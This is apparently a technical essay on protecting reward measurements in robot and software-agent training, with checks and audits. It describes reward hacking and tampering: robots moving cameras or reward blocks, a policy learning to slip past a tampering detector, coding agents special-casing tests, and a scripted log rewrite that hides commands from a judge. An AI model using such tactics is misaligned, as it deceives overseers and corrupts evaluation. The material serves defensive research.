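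A builder who has labelled attempts can train a success classifier instead. Luo and colleagues trained one for the second drawer layout on 384 attempts labelled by the simulator. It gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.05, below the overall mean of 0.12. Policies trained on it gained 15.8 points in success with no increase in wrong-object failures. Multiplying its score by Robometer's gave almost the same result, so the general model added nothing measurable to a good classifier. But the classifier's training examples included attempts by policies that had already trained against a learned reward. A builder starting from scratch would not have those examples and might get a weaker classifier.

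## Keeping the sensor out of the robot's reach

Testing a reward on the starting policy's attempts assumes that the sensor will measure success the same way throughout training. This assumption fails if the robot can tamper with the sensor, for example by turning the camera towards a neighbouring socket that already holds a plug.

### When tampering pays

In their reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues give two conditions for an incentive to tamper. The robot must be able to cause some change, and that change must raise the reward it observes. To find such incentives, they draw causal influence diagrams, in which a square is a decision, a diamond is a reward, a circle is anything else, and arrows run from causes to effects. For the plug task, a small diagram would have two paths from the square to the diamond:

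- arm's movement → plug's position → camera image → reward
- arm's movement → camera's position → camera image → reward

The designer wants training to use the path through the plug, but the path through the camera's position makes tampering possible. The robot can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from a decision to a reward, so removing one arrow from the camera path removes the incentive to move the camera. Mounting the camera beyond the arm's reach removes the arrow from the arm to the camera. Changing how training uses the reading can break the path at the other end.

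A diagram like this can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing could affect another. For example, the arm may be able to reach a camera on a heavy steel post but not move it. Protecting the camera does not prevent exploitation, because the plug path remains open.

The diagram also gives a reason to use separate cameras for the policy and the reward. If a camera affects the reward only by informing the robot's later movements, the robot's only incentive is to make the picture more informative, for example by moving its wrist for a better view. If the same camera also supplies the reward, the robot can increase its reward by making the picture misleading.

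### What extra data can repair

The 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues covers the case where the robot can reach states in which the channel is already wrong. Each state s has a true reward and a corruption function C_s:

observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s)

The function C_s, which maps the true reward in state s to the reward the robot observes, leaves the reward unchanged in most states. For the house robot whose shower short-circuits its sensor, C_s turns any true reward into 1 in the shower. If corruption can take any form, the paper's argument about two worlds with identical observed rewards implies that every learning rule's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible rule.

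Limiting the number of corrupt states does not solve the problem by itself. Everitt and colleagues construct cases with n risky states, only two of them corrupt, in which the long-run regret per step is 1 − 1/n, which approaches the maximum of 1 as n grows. This applies even to a robot that treats the observed reward as evidence about the true reward instead of maximising it. The robot learns about each state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other evidence to contradict a corrupt reading.

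The solution is to let the robot learn about a state from somewhere else. Suppose at most q states are corrupt, and the robot can eventually visit every state. It can then learn the true rewards if, for each state, one of these conditions holds:

- It can observe that state's reward from at least one safe state, where the channel is known to work.
- It can observe that state's reward from more than 2q different states.

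The second condition works by majority vote. If q is 2, at least three of five observations are correct. On a workbench, a person who parks the arm and looks directly at the plug comes close to meeting the first condition. If the arm had turned the camera, reviewing the recording does not meet it, because the recording also shows the wrong socket.

When no extra data is available, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation, choosing at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. They tested it on a grid of 25 squares. One corrupt square had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Each goal square had a true reward of 0.9, and each empty square had 0.1. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs.

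| Method | One goal square | Four goal squares |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, a standard algorithm | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Quantilisation, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Quantilisation, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt square. The theory gives a threshold of 0.8 for this grid, but it relies on good states being plentiful, and the grid had only one goal square. A real robot also usually cannot earn reward by staying in one state. Everitt and colleagues describe their more general version as unsuitable for practical use.

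### A bucket over the head

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small world in which a robot waters tomatoes by walking over them. At every step, each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out. The reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered, while a hidden score counts those that really are. When the robot stands on one particular square, a bucket covers its head and makes every tomato look watered.

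Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per run. Both learned to use the bucket, earning high rewards but low hidden scores. Nothing in the reward distinguishes the bucket from a sprinkler that waters every plant, so the test could seem unfair. The researchers accept that the task looks impossible for a robot that learns only from its reward. They chose it to encourage methods that use other information about what the designer wants.

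*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) gave a text version of this world to language models without training them on it. GPT-5-mini had an average observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41, which suggests that it sometimes used the bucket. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both, so its observations appear to have been accurate. This is weaker evidence than the original experiment, because the prompts did not state the goal and because a model that had settled on the bucket would have had a much higher observed reward than GPT-5-mini's, given a maximum of about 55.

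### Storing the reward in movable blocks

Most simulators send the reward to the learning algorithm through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can alter. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removes that protection. In its three-dimensional world, the distance between two blocks on the floor stores the reward, and the robot can push or carry both blocks.

At each step, software records the new reward by positioning one block, the offset block, and the learning algorithm then reads its distance from a second block, the base block. Pushing the offset block falsifies only one reading, because the software repositions it at the next step. Pushing the base block falsifies every later reading, because the software still positions the offset block relative to where the base block started. On a real workbench, an arm passing in front of the camera would cause a temporary error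 like the first, and an arm knocking the camera out of position would cause a lasting error like the second.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained robots in this world to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1 point each. A large apple behind a door the robot had to unlock was worth 10 points, and collecting it ended the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored value ever differed from the intended value by more than 10.

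| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the robot cannot touch | 6% | 14.8 |

With ordinary training, the robot went straight to the blocks, carried them around and ignored the apples. Most results are averages over only two training runs, but the differences in score are too large for that to matter much. The robot in the last row gained nothing from moving the blocks but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, which indicates how often tampering happens by accident.

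A network trained to detect tampering needs more than high accuracy on recorded attempts, as the success classifiers did. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector on labelled examples, then subtracted its estimated probability of tampering from the reward and ended the episode when that probability exceeded 0.5. When the robot had not trained against the detector, it caught every episode with tampering. A robot that did train against it learned to go back and forth between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

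### Asking about an action the robot did not take

Decoupled approval breaks the tampering path at the training end. It uses approval, a supervisor's score for how good an action is, including its later consequences. Each step of training works as follows:

1. The policy draws two actions independently, one to perform and one to ask about.
2. The robot performs the first action, which may disturb the channel.
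3. The supervisor scores the second action, and the score passes through the channel.
4. The algorithm uses that score to make the second action more or less likely.

Suppose the robot can either collect an apple, which deserves a score of 1, or push a block, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to any score the robot receives. In ordinary training, pushing scores 10 and collecting scores 1, so training favours pushing. Now suppose the policy independently draws one action to perform and another to ask about, choosing each option half the time. The robot pushes the block in half of all steps, whichever action it asks about, so tampering adds an average of 5 to both scores. Collecting then averages 6 and pushing 5, so training favours collecting.

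The general proof is short. Let d be the deserved score of the action in question, c the amount added by tampering, and g the direction in which the policy's settings must change to make that action more likely. The average update is:

E[(d + c)g] = E[dg] + E[c]E[g] = E[dg]

The second term splits into a product of expectations because the policy draws the two actions independently. One of these, E[g], is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes the others less likely. The product is therefore zero, so the tampering cancels out on average.

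This proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every score. It fails if tampering raises the scores of some actions more than others, or replaces every score with the same number. The experiment also had an unusually good supervisor, a network that had already learned the task from a reward the robot could not tamper with.

For a real arm, the main difficulty is finding a supervisor that can score a proposed movement without the arm making it. A camera can photograph only the results of movements that happened, so a success classifier that relies on its images can't supply this score. The builder would need a person or a separate model that can predict whether a proposed movement will help.

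### Planning only one step ahead

In the apple task, scoring each action on its own reduced tampering from 78% to 18%, even without decoupling. The robot no longer went looking for the blocks, but it still disturbed blocks it passed on its way to an apple. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method on the same principle and tests it on a camera.

The test is a four-by-four grid with a robot, two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the right-hand end of the bottom row points along the row towards the hole. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The episode ends after 50 steps, or earlier if the camera detects a box going in. The designer wants only one box in the hole, but the robot can block the camera's view with one box, push the other into the hole undetected, and then push in the first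 as well.

Blocking the camera earns nothing at the time. It pays only because ordinary reinforcement learning passes the later reward back to the earlier moves that made it possible. MONA removes that link by training each action only on:

reward for this step + approval for this step

To give its approval rating, an overseer predicts how useful the action will be, without observing what happens afterwards. An overseer who wants one box in the hole has no reason to approve of blocking the camera, so training does not favour that behaviour.

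With accurate approval, the robot trained with MONA learned to push in one box. When Farquhar and colleagues let training count rewards further into the future, the robot became more likely to block the camera. They also started with a policy that always blocked the camera, and the robot unlearned this when trained with MONA. This indicates that MONA changes which behaviour training favours, not just whether the robot discovers the trick.

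MONA makes the robot depend on the overseer's foresight. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the robot needed to count rewards over more steps to do the task well, which also gave it more opportunity to block the camera. Even with large errors, they could find a setting that gave good performance without blocking, but a builder would have to find that setting without knowing how many steps a successful trick takes. The robot also misses good strategies that the overseer would not recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. They do not recommend MONA for current systems and suggest better monitoring first.

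Robot arms make the choice of horizon harder. An arm that acts ten times a second might hit a nearby camera within ten steps, while inserting a plug can take 100. A horizon short enough to rule out hitting the camera is much too short for the task, so approval would have to guide nearly all of it. MONA also offers no protection if one action is enough to disable the camera. The approval can't come from observed outcomes either, because the unwanted strategy returned when Farquhar and colleagues tried this in a separate experiment on loan decisions.

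### Comparing the channels

All of these tampering experiments were run in simulation. They show that ordinary training leads to tampering when a way to do it is easy to find, but they don't measure how often a real arm would find one. Kumar and colleagues point out that real robots often work in an area physically separate from the computers that calculate their rewards, which rules out some kinds of tampering.

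They also list factors that make tampering more likely. Two are especially useful for comparing sensors: how close the task brings the robot to the channel, and how long a disturbance lasts. The table compares the channels a builder might use on both factors.

| Channel | What it would take to corrupt it | How close the task brings the robot | How long the error lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body sensors | A collision or wear that shifts a sensor's zero point | The sensors are part of the robot | Until someone recalibrates them |
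| Markers on the object | A finger over a marker, or a marker that slips or rubs off | The robot handles the marked object | Until the finger moves or someone replaces the marker |
| Wrist camera | A smeared lens or a knock to the mount | Within centimetres of the work | Until someone cleans or realigns it |
| Fixed camera | An arm across the view or a blow to the mount | Depends on where it is mounted | Until the arm moves or someone realigns the camera |
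| Classifier weights | Misleading images or labels that enter retraining | No physical contact needed | Through later versions of the classifier |
| Reward computer | Access to its cables, power switch or files | None, if it stands outside the workspace | Possibly the rest of training |

Body sensors and wrist cameras move with the arm, so they can't be placed out of its reach. A builder can only make them sturdy and check them often. A fixed camera benefits most from careful placement, which is a good reason to use one for the final check of success, even if the policy relies on a wrist camera.

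If the classifier keeps learning from the robot's attempts, the robot can influence the classifier's weights without physical access to them. Everitt and colleagues call this feedback tampering. Freezing the classifier prevents this but also rules out the updates that help it cope with new lighting and new kinds of failure. A compromise is to retrain it between sessions, using labels from people who have looked at the bench itself.

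### Protecting a real sensor

The first step in mounting the camera is to measure how far the robot can reach. An arm with an 85 cm reach holding a 20 cm tool can touch objects about 105 cm away. The camera, its bracket and its cable should all be farther away than that, with a longer lens to make up for the distance. A frame bolted to the floor or wall is better than one bolted to the robot's table, where a hard collision could knock the camera out of alignment.

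If the camera has to be within the arm's reach, the software that controls the motors can block any command that would bring the arm into a protected zone around it. The limit has to cover the elbow and any object in the gripper, not just the fingertips, and it has to be in software that training cannot change. The zone prevents collisions with the camera, but the arm can still obstruct the view from farther away.

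Sensor checks can catch what these limits miss. For a fixed camera, the builder can put a printed pattern on the bench and have software confirm that it appears in the right place before each attempt and again when the attempt is judged. This test is sensitive, since turning a camera by one degree shifts its view of a bench one metre away by about 17 mm, or 17 pixels at 1 mm per pixel. A small light that blinks in a changing sequence would also reveal a frozen image. For a gripper, closing the empty fingers between attempts shows whether wear has shifted the zero point.

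A policy can train against these checks too, as it did against the learned detector, but a fixed rule about the pattern's position is much harder to exploit. If the software allows a shift of only two pixels, the camera cannot have turned far enough to show a different socket. The checks are worth running even when the robot has nothing to gain from tampering, because accidental knocks can move the camera.

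The reward calculation should run on a separate computer outside the workspace, with its cables and power supply also out of the robot's reach. The program that runs the policy needs to send images and receive rewards, but it doesn't need permission to edit the classifier, the threshold or the stored rewards.

Finally, the builder needs a rule for when a reading disappears during an attempt. Repeating the last reading is risky, because the arm could cover the camera just after a false success and keep the reward. Ending the attempt without reward is safer, and it would have removed the benefit of blocking the camera in Farquhar and colleagues' grid.

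But if each step carries a penalty, a robot can score better by ending an attempt early. Suppose each step subtracts 0.01 from the score, an attempt lasts up to 50 steps, and a success after 30 steps adds 1. A failed attempt then scores −0.50 and a successful one scores 0.70. If covering the camera at step 5 ends the attempt, the score is −0.05. A robot that tries the task and succeeds with probability p averages 1.2p − 0.5, so covering the camera scores better whenever p is below about 38%, which is likely early in training. The remedy is to subtract the penalty for all 50 steps when a reading is lost, so that covering the camera scores −0.50, the same as failing.

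## Checking the sensor with a second measurement

A policy can exploit its classifier's mistakes even when it cannot reach the camera, and the builder cannot tell from the rewards when this happens. To detect it, the builder needs a held-out measurement of success, one that is never used to train the policy.

### Why a rising reward proves little

With a pass-or-fail classifier, the average reward is the share of attempts that pass:

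share passed = share that succeed and pass + share that fail and pass

The success rate that a classifier reports includes both real successes and failures it wrongly accepts. If that rate rises from 40% to 80% during training, it could mean that the robot succeeds twice as often or that the classifier accepts many more failures. The nut-assembly policy in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* never completed its task, yet the reward from its vision-language judge rose as it trained.

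Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues documented this pattern in detail in language models in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a model to answer medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three stronger models from different companies graded answers to 300 test questions in each field. These grades were not used in training. The scores from GPT-4o-mini rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and levelled off.

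Mahmoud and colleagues also examined the criteria that the training judge had newly counted as met since the last check. With the weaker training judge, the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a more accurate judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. In every run, the training judge's own score peaked at or near the end, so it never gave a reason to stop, even though the panel's score had peaked midway with the weaker judge.

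### An audit routine

Wan and colleagues propose a similar protocol for robots. At each checkpoint, or saved version of the policy, the builder takes the attempts that the training judge passed, hands them to a panel of judges that the policy never trained against, and reports the fraction that the panel rejects. They also propose a measure of how much of the improvement is real:

real share of the gain = rise in the panel's score / rise in the training judge's score

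If the training judge's pass rate rises from 30% to 80% and the panel's from 28% to 53%, the ratio is 25/50, so the panel confirms half of the gain. A negative ratio means the panel's scores for the policy fall while the reward rises. The ratio is unstable when the training gain is small, so a builder should report both changes too. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), another study of language models, uses much the same routine every 20 training steps, with one stronger judge instead of a panel.

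For the plug task, the audit could go as follows:

1. **Choose the held-out measurement before training.** It should fail in different ways from the reward. For a camera classifier, it could be a person examining the plug or a tester that detects a live connection.
2. **Measure a baseline.** The attempts labelled for the check before training can supply it.
3. **Take a random sample of passed attempts at regular intervals.** In a run of 5,000 attempts, every 1,000 is a reasonable start. The sample should also include some rejected attempts, to find missed successes, and the person labelling them should not know the classifier's verdicts.
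4. **Set the stopping rule in advance.** For example, pause training when the share of false successes is clearly above 5%, or when the reward has risen over two audits but held-out success has not. Then return to the checkpoint with the highest held-out success and repair the channel.

Choosing the checkpoint that scores highest on the held-out measurement slightly optimises for that measurement, and the highest score is partly luck. The final success rate should therefore come from fresh trials.

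The false-success rate, meaning the share of passed attempts that actually failed, also depends on how good the policy is. If the policy succeeds with probability p, and the classifier passes a share a of failures and rejects a share b of successes, then:

false-success rate = a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + (1 − b)p]

With a at 10% and b at 0, the rate is 13% when the robot succeeds 40% of the time and 2.4% when it succeeds 80% of the time, so the rate should fall as the robot improves. Even a steady rate can therefore be a warning. If it were still 13% at a success rate of 80%, the classifier would be passing 60% of failures instead of 10%.

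### How many attempts to check

Suppose the classifier has passed 100 episodes and a person rejects 12 of them. The estimated false-success rate is 12%, and the Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p̂ = 0.12, n = 100 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from 7% to 20%. This is enough to show that the rate is above a 5% limit, so training should pause. The interval is too wide to show whether the rate is closer to one pass in 14 or one in five.

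Smaller changes take more labels to detect. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the builder could check 170 passed episodes and raise the alarm if 14 or more turn out to be failures. The alarm would go off about 5% of the time if the true rate were 5%, and about 81% of the time if it were 10%. At 15 seconds per episode, the labelling takes about 43 minutes.

That rule compares one batch with a fixed limit. Comparing two checkpoints takes more, because chance affects both. For the same 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, each batch needs about:

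n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90] / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 340

Repeated audits also increase the chance of a false alarm. Over 20 audits at a true rate of 5%, the 170-episode rule would produce at least one false alarm about 60% of the time. Checking a second batch of 170 before stopping reduces that to about 4%, although it also misses more real rises. All these figures assume independent episodes, and a hundred attempts from the same starting position provide less information than a hundred from different ones.

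### Testing the result by pulling on it

Sometimes a picture of the result doesn't show whether the task succeeded. A loose bottle cap can look the same as a tight one, and an unlocked door can look the same as a locked one. But if the robot pulls on the door, it opens only if it is unlocked, so the next picture shows whether it was locked. The drop test for grasping works the same way, by opening the gripper to see whether anything falls out.

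Huang, Hu and Jayaraman (2022), in *Training Robots to Evaluate Robots*, had robots learn such probes instead of writing them by hand. Their method has four steps:

1. Use VICE, the method that treats the policy's own states as negatives, to train a classifier D and a first policy. In the door task, this policy learns to close the door without reliably locking it.
2. Run that policy and keep the results as examples of failure.
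3. Start the robot in front of either a real success, such as a locked door, or one of those failures. Train a second policy, the probe, to act so that D can tell which it was. The reward is log D for a success and log(1 − D) for a failure.
4. Train the final task policy, running the probe after each attempt. The reward at the end is D(o_T) + 1000 · D(o*), where o_T is the observation before the probe and o* the one after it.

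They tested the method on three tasks. In the first, a simulated hand closed a door and turned a latch that it could not observe. The probe learned to pull the door's handle, and it identified successes and failures correctly 99% of the time. In the second, a simulated arm stacked three identical-looking blocks, one of which was much heavier and had to go at the bottom. The probe learned to poke the bottom block and was correct 85% of the time. In the third, a real robot claw tightened a screw. The probe learned to try gently to unscrew it and was correct 98% of the time.

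| Reward for the task policy | Door | Blocks | Screw |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICE, without a probe | 3% | 31% | 2% |
| Hand-written probe | Not tested | 61% | 85% |
| Learned probe | 64% | 85% | 82% |
| Learned probe, with retries | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| True state | 71% | 96% | 87% |

In the fourth row, the robot also used its probe after training and retried whenever the probe indicated failure, up to ten times. This explains how it could beat a policy trained on the true state. When Huang and colleagues gave the true-state policy for the door ten retries and a perfect check, it reached 98%. With ten retries and no check, it fell to 60% because it tended to turn the latch too far.

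### Can the policy satisfy only the probe?

In principle, the final policy can learn to fool the probe, because the probe learns from the first policy's failures and then stays fixed while the final policy trains. Any frozen classifier has this weakness. A policy rewarded for doors that don't open when pulled could learn to jam the door instead of locking it. A plug wedged at an angle might also resist a pull.

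Huang and colleagues measured success from the true state, not from the probe's output, so the gains in the table are real. In the tests with retries, a run ended when the probe indicated success or after ten tries. False successes can therefore account for at most the runs that failed, which were about 4% for the door, 12% for the blocks and 1% for the screw. These limits apply to three short tasks and one training procedure, and they don't show what would happen if a policy trained against the probe for much longer.

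A builder who uses a pull test as the reward should therefore check it with another measurement, such as the electrical connection. The pull must also be strong enough to dislodge a plug resting on the rim but too weak to pull out a seated one. In the block task, the probe often knocked over good towers, and training it took about 7,000 towers. The screw task needed only one tightened screw, because the gentle test did not undo it.

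### When two judges count as one

A panel adds evidence only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose two judges each pass 10% of failures. If their errors are independent, both pass the same failure 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both pass it 6% of the time. For k judges with an average error correlation of ρ, a common estimate of the number of independent judges is:

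effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine language models from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, making the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

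More accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges that choose the better of two written answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged about 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provide only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Across all six frontier models tested, models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company.

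Adding five weaker open-weight models to the six frontier models raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% vs. 93.3%). Independence helps find mistakes, but it doesn't make a weak judge's vote reliable.

These studies used text, and correlations for robot videos may differ. The drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues suggest that models judging robot videos also share errors. Robometer and RoboReward both overrated wrong-object failures, so RoboReward would have been a poor check on a policy trained on Robometer. Both models started from Qwen3-VL and trained on robot recordings, so the shared error could come from the common network, similar training data or both.

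The policy can also make the same mistakes as its judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language-model judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accept wrong answers they would also have given. A robot policy built on the same pretrained network as its judge could confuse the same two objects.

Success classifiers that use the same camera share its blind spots, no matter how different their networks are. The table compares held-out measurements that could be used to check a classifier that reads one fixed camera.

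| Held-out measurement | What it shares with the training classifier |
|---|---|
| Second classifier trained on the same images | Camera, labels and perhaps the pretrained network |
| General vision-language model on the same camera | Camera and perhaps the pretrained network |
| Classifier on a camera at another angle | The labeller's idea of success and perhaps the pretrained network |
| Person watching the recording | Camera |
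| Person examining the plug | The definition of success |
| Live electrical connection | Almost nothing |

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Hossain et al., 2026) points out that a panel of judges cannot reveal errors that all its members make, and recommends using a small set of trusted labels to find them. For a robot, that could mean examining the plug by hand after 100 attempts and counting how often all the judges passed a failure. The builder should also count episodes instead of votes, because three judges scoring 170 episodes do not provide 510 independent observations.

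### Evaluating robots overnight

Held-out trials take robot time and usually human time. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that comparing the robot model OpenVLA with its competitors took more than 2,500 attempts and over 100 hours of human work. The AutoEval system runs such trials unattended. A robot arm attempts a task, a classifier judges the final image, and another learned policy puts the objects back. If resetting fails repeatedly, the system sends a message to a person.

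For each scene, the team labelled about 1,000 images and used them to adapt PaliGemma, an open vision-language model. They deployed a classifier only if its accuracy was above 95%. In one 24-hour test, the system ran about 850 episodes and needed help three times.

AutoEval's success rates had an average correlation of 0.942 with those from evaluations run by people, across six policies and five tasks with 50 trials per combination. To check the rankings, the paper measured the largest gap in success rate between each policy and any policy that AutoEval ranked in the wrong order relative to it. These gaps averaged only 1.5 percentage points.

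However, AutoEval counted more successes than people did in ten of the 30 combinations and fewer in only two. On cloth folding, it counted 12 successes out of 50 for the policy Open π0, while people counted 3. This moved the policy from fourth place to second. The two methods used separate trials, so chance may explain part of the gap. But when the team examined 50 AutoEval trials on another task, they found three false successes and no other evaluation errors, which also suggests that the system somewhat overcounts successes.

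AutoEval is therefore a good way to compare policies that never trained on its classifier. If a builder used the same classifier as a reward, these agreement figures would no longer apply. Long unattended runs can also change the robot. After about eight hours, the arm's motors overheated and its success rate fell, so AutoEval added a 20-minute break every six hours. Without the breaks, someone auditing the results might have attributed the drop to the policy.

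### The human verdict as reference

Most of these checks eventually rely on a person's judgment. People's verdicts also work well as rewards. In the robot-arm tests by Lee and colleagues, policies trained on a person's verdicts did better than those trained on either model's verdicts. The longer an attempt lasts, the smaller the share of time spent on the verdict. If a verdict takes 15 seconds, it more than doubles the time for a ten-second plug insertion but adds only 2.5% to a ten-minute task.

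This helps explain why some large systems still use human labels. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe RECAP, a training method from the company Physical Intelligence. It taught robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Each attempt gets a label for success or failure, which determines the reward:

r_t = 0 at the end of a success, −C at the end of a failure, and −1 at every other step

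Here C is a large constant. A network learns from these rewards to predict how many steps remain until success, which gives the policy feedback throughout the attempt. One round of training used 300 attempts for T-shirts and shorts, and 960 for boxes, so the number of labels was manageable. The method more than doubled hourly completions of the hardest tasks. Amin and colleagues list its reliance on human labelling as a limitation.

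To measure the final success rates, raters judged each attempt on several aspects of quality, and the team combined their answers into one label. Specific criteria can catch faults that a general impression would miss. In one test, a folded shirt counted as a success only if its collar was centred and facing up, and the trained policy succeeded 97% of the time. But people can judge only what they can observe. A bad-tasting espresso could look the same as a good one, and would then pass both in training and in the final test.

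People also make mistakes and disagree. Mahmoud and colleagues report that their panel members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other, which leaves room for error on both sides. If a person catches a share c of the false successes and wrongly rejects a share w of the real ones, then:

measured rate = c × true rate + w × (1 − true rate)

With c at 90% and w at 2%, a measured false-success rate of 12% corresponds to a true rate of about 11%, so the person's errors hardly change the estimate. But a measured rate of 3% corresponds to a true rate of only about 1%, because most of the rejections are the person's mistakes. Before relying on such a low figure, the builder should have two people label the same 50 episodes separately and examine the plug itself when their labels differ.

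## Which principles carry over to general AI agents

Developers can also train software agents by reinforcement learning, and the reward then comes through a measurement channel much like a robot's sensor. These agents include computer-use agents, which are language models that operate a phone or desktop computer by clicking and typing, and coding agents, which edit files and run commands.

| Robot's channel | Software agent's channel | What it can miss |
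|---|---|---|
| Body sensors | The agent's log of its actions and its closing report | Whether the actions had any effect |
| Camera | Screenshots | Unsaved work, or anything behind another window |
| Sensor on the object | A program that reads files, databases and settings | Layout and appearance, or data stored somewhere else |

Six principles from the robot experiments have counterparts here, and tests on software agents support some of them better than others.

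### Measuring the effect where it occurs

On a computer, this means reading the saved file instead of a picture of the screen. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) generated programs that read the state of 33 desktop applications. These programs agreed with human judges on 113 of 120 attempts, while a language model judging from screenshots agreed on 95. The language model could miss small mistakes, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells.

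The programs needed a lot of repair first. On 450 simple trial tasks, they disagreed with a language model's assessment 159 times, and 76 of those disagreements came from faults in the programs. Before the repairs, reading the application's state had only a small advantage, with 85% agreement with people compared with 79% for the screenshot judge. Fixing most of the faults raised the programs' agreement to 94%. The comparison favours the programs somewhat, because Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks that code could not fully check. For example, code may find an arrow in a diagram but be unable to tell whether it visibly connects the right boxes.

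*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found even less benefit from state checks that a model writes without first exploring the application. The table shows the share of failed attempts that each judge accepted.

| Test environment | Screenshot judge | Generated state check | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% |
| OSWorld (desktop apps) | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% |
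| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% |

Some of the generated checks looked for data in the wrong place. VeriCUA explores the application before it lists the requirements, then checks each one through the screen or the stored data. The correct answers in this test came from the benchmarks' own programs, which also read application state, so the comparison may favour judges that do the same.

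The principle also applies to software, where it is easier to follow because reading a database doesn't require attaching a marker or wiring up a connector. But the builder still has to find out which file or record contains the result.

### Keeping the checks out of the agent's reach

A builder can bolt a camera to the wall beyond a robot's reach, but a coding agent often works in the same folder as the tests that determine its score. SWE-bench, a widely used set of real software bugs, installs the agent's changes in a container, an isolated software environment, and runs the tests there. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) points out that the evaluator relies on results from inside this container, although the agent's changes can alter them. Restoring the original test files doesn't solve this, because other files can also affect the reported results.

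Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, describes a design that separates the two:

1. The agent works in a container with no network connection.
2. A program outside the container keeps a signed record of every command.
3. When the agent finishes, the container stops, and the host computer copies the agent's files.
4. The host runs hidden tests on the copy in new containers that the agent never enters.

Cutting off the network also stops the agent from looking up the answer. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent that searched GitHub for the exact title of the bug report it was supposed to resolve.

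Ghosh used this design to measure cheating on programming tasks from ImpossibleBench. Half of the impossible tasks have one test that requires a wrong answer, and the other half have two tests that contradict each other. No correct program can pass, so every pass counts as cheating. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks, or 22%, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%.

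In every case, the agent had added a special rule to its program to produce the wrong answer that the test required. The agents had permission to edit the tests, but none of these passes relied on an edited test, so locking the tests would not have prevented any of the cheats. The cheats were more like a robot exploiting a working camera than tampering with one, because the tests ran as written and the program passed them without doing the job.

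A defence against tampering is still needed, since some models modified tests in the earlier ImpossibleBench results. In a scripted demonstration, Ghosh showed that rewriting the agent's own copy of its log could hide two commands from a simple keyword-based judge, while the signed record still contained them. Sonnet never altered its log in 40 trial runs, but with so few runs the true rate could still be as high as about 7% (at 95% confidence).

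### Holding out a second measurement

An easy way to do this is to withhold some of the tests. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating by coding agents, the agent can read and edit the visible tests, but a random 30% of the original tests, up to ten, are missing from its folder, and it gets no information about them. A program that has only memorised the visible answers will probably fail the hidden tests.

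*SpecBench* (2026) uses hidden tests of a different kind. Its visible tests check each feature separately, and its hidden tests combine the features as a real user would. The measure is:

gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

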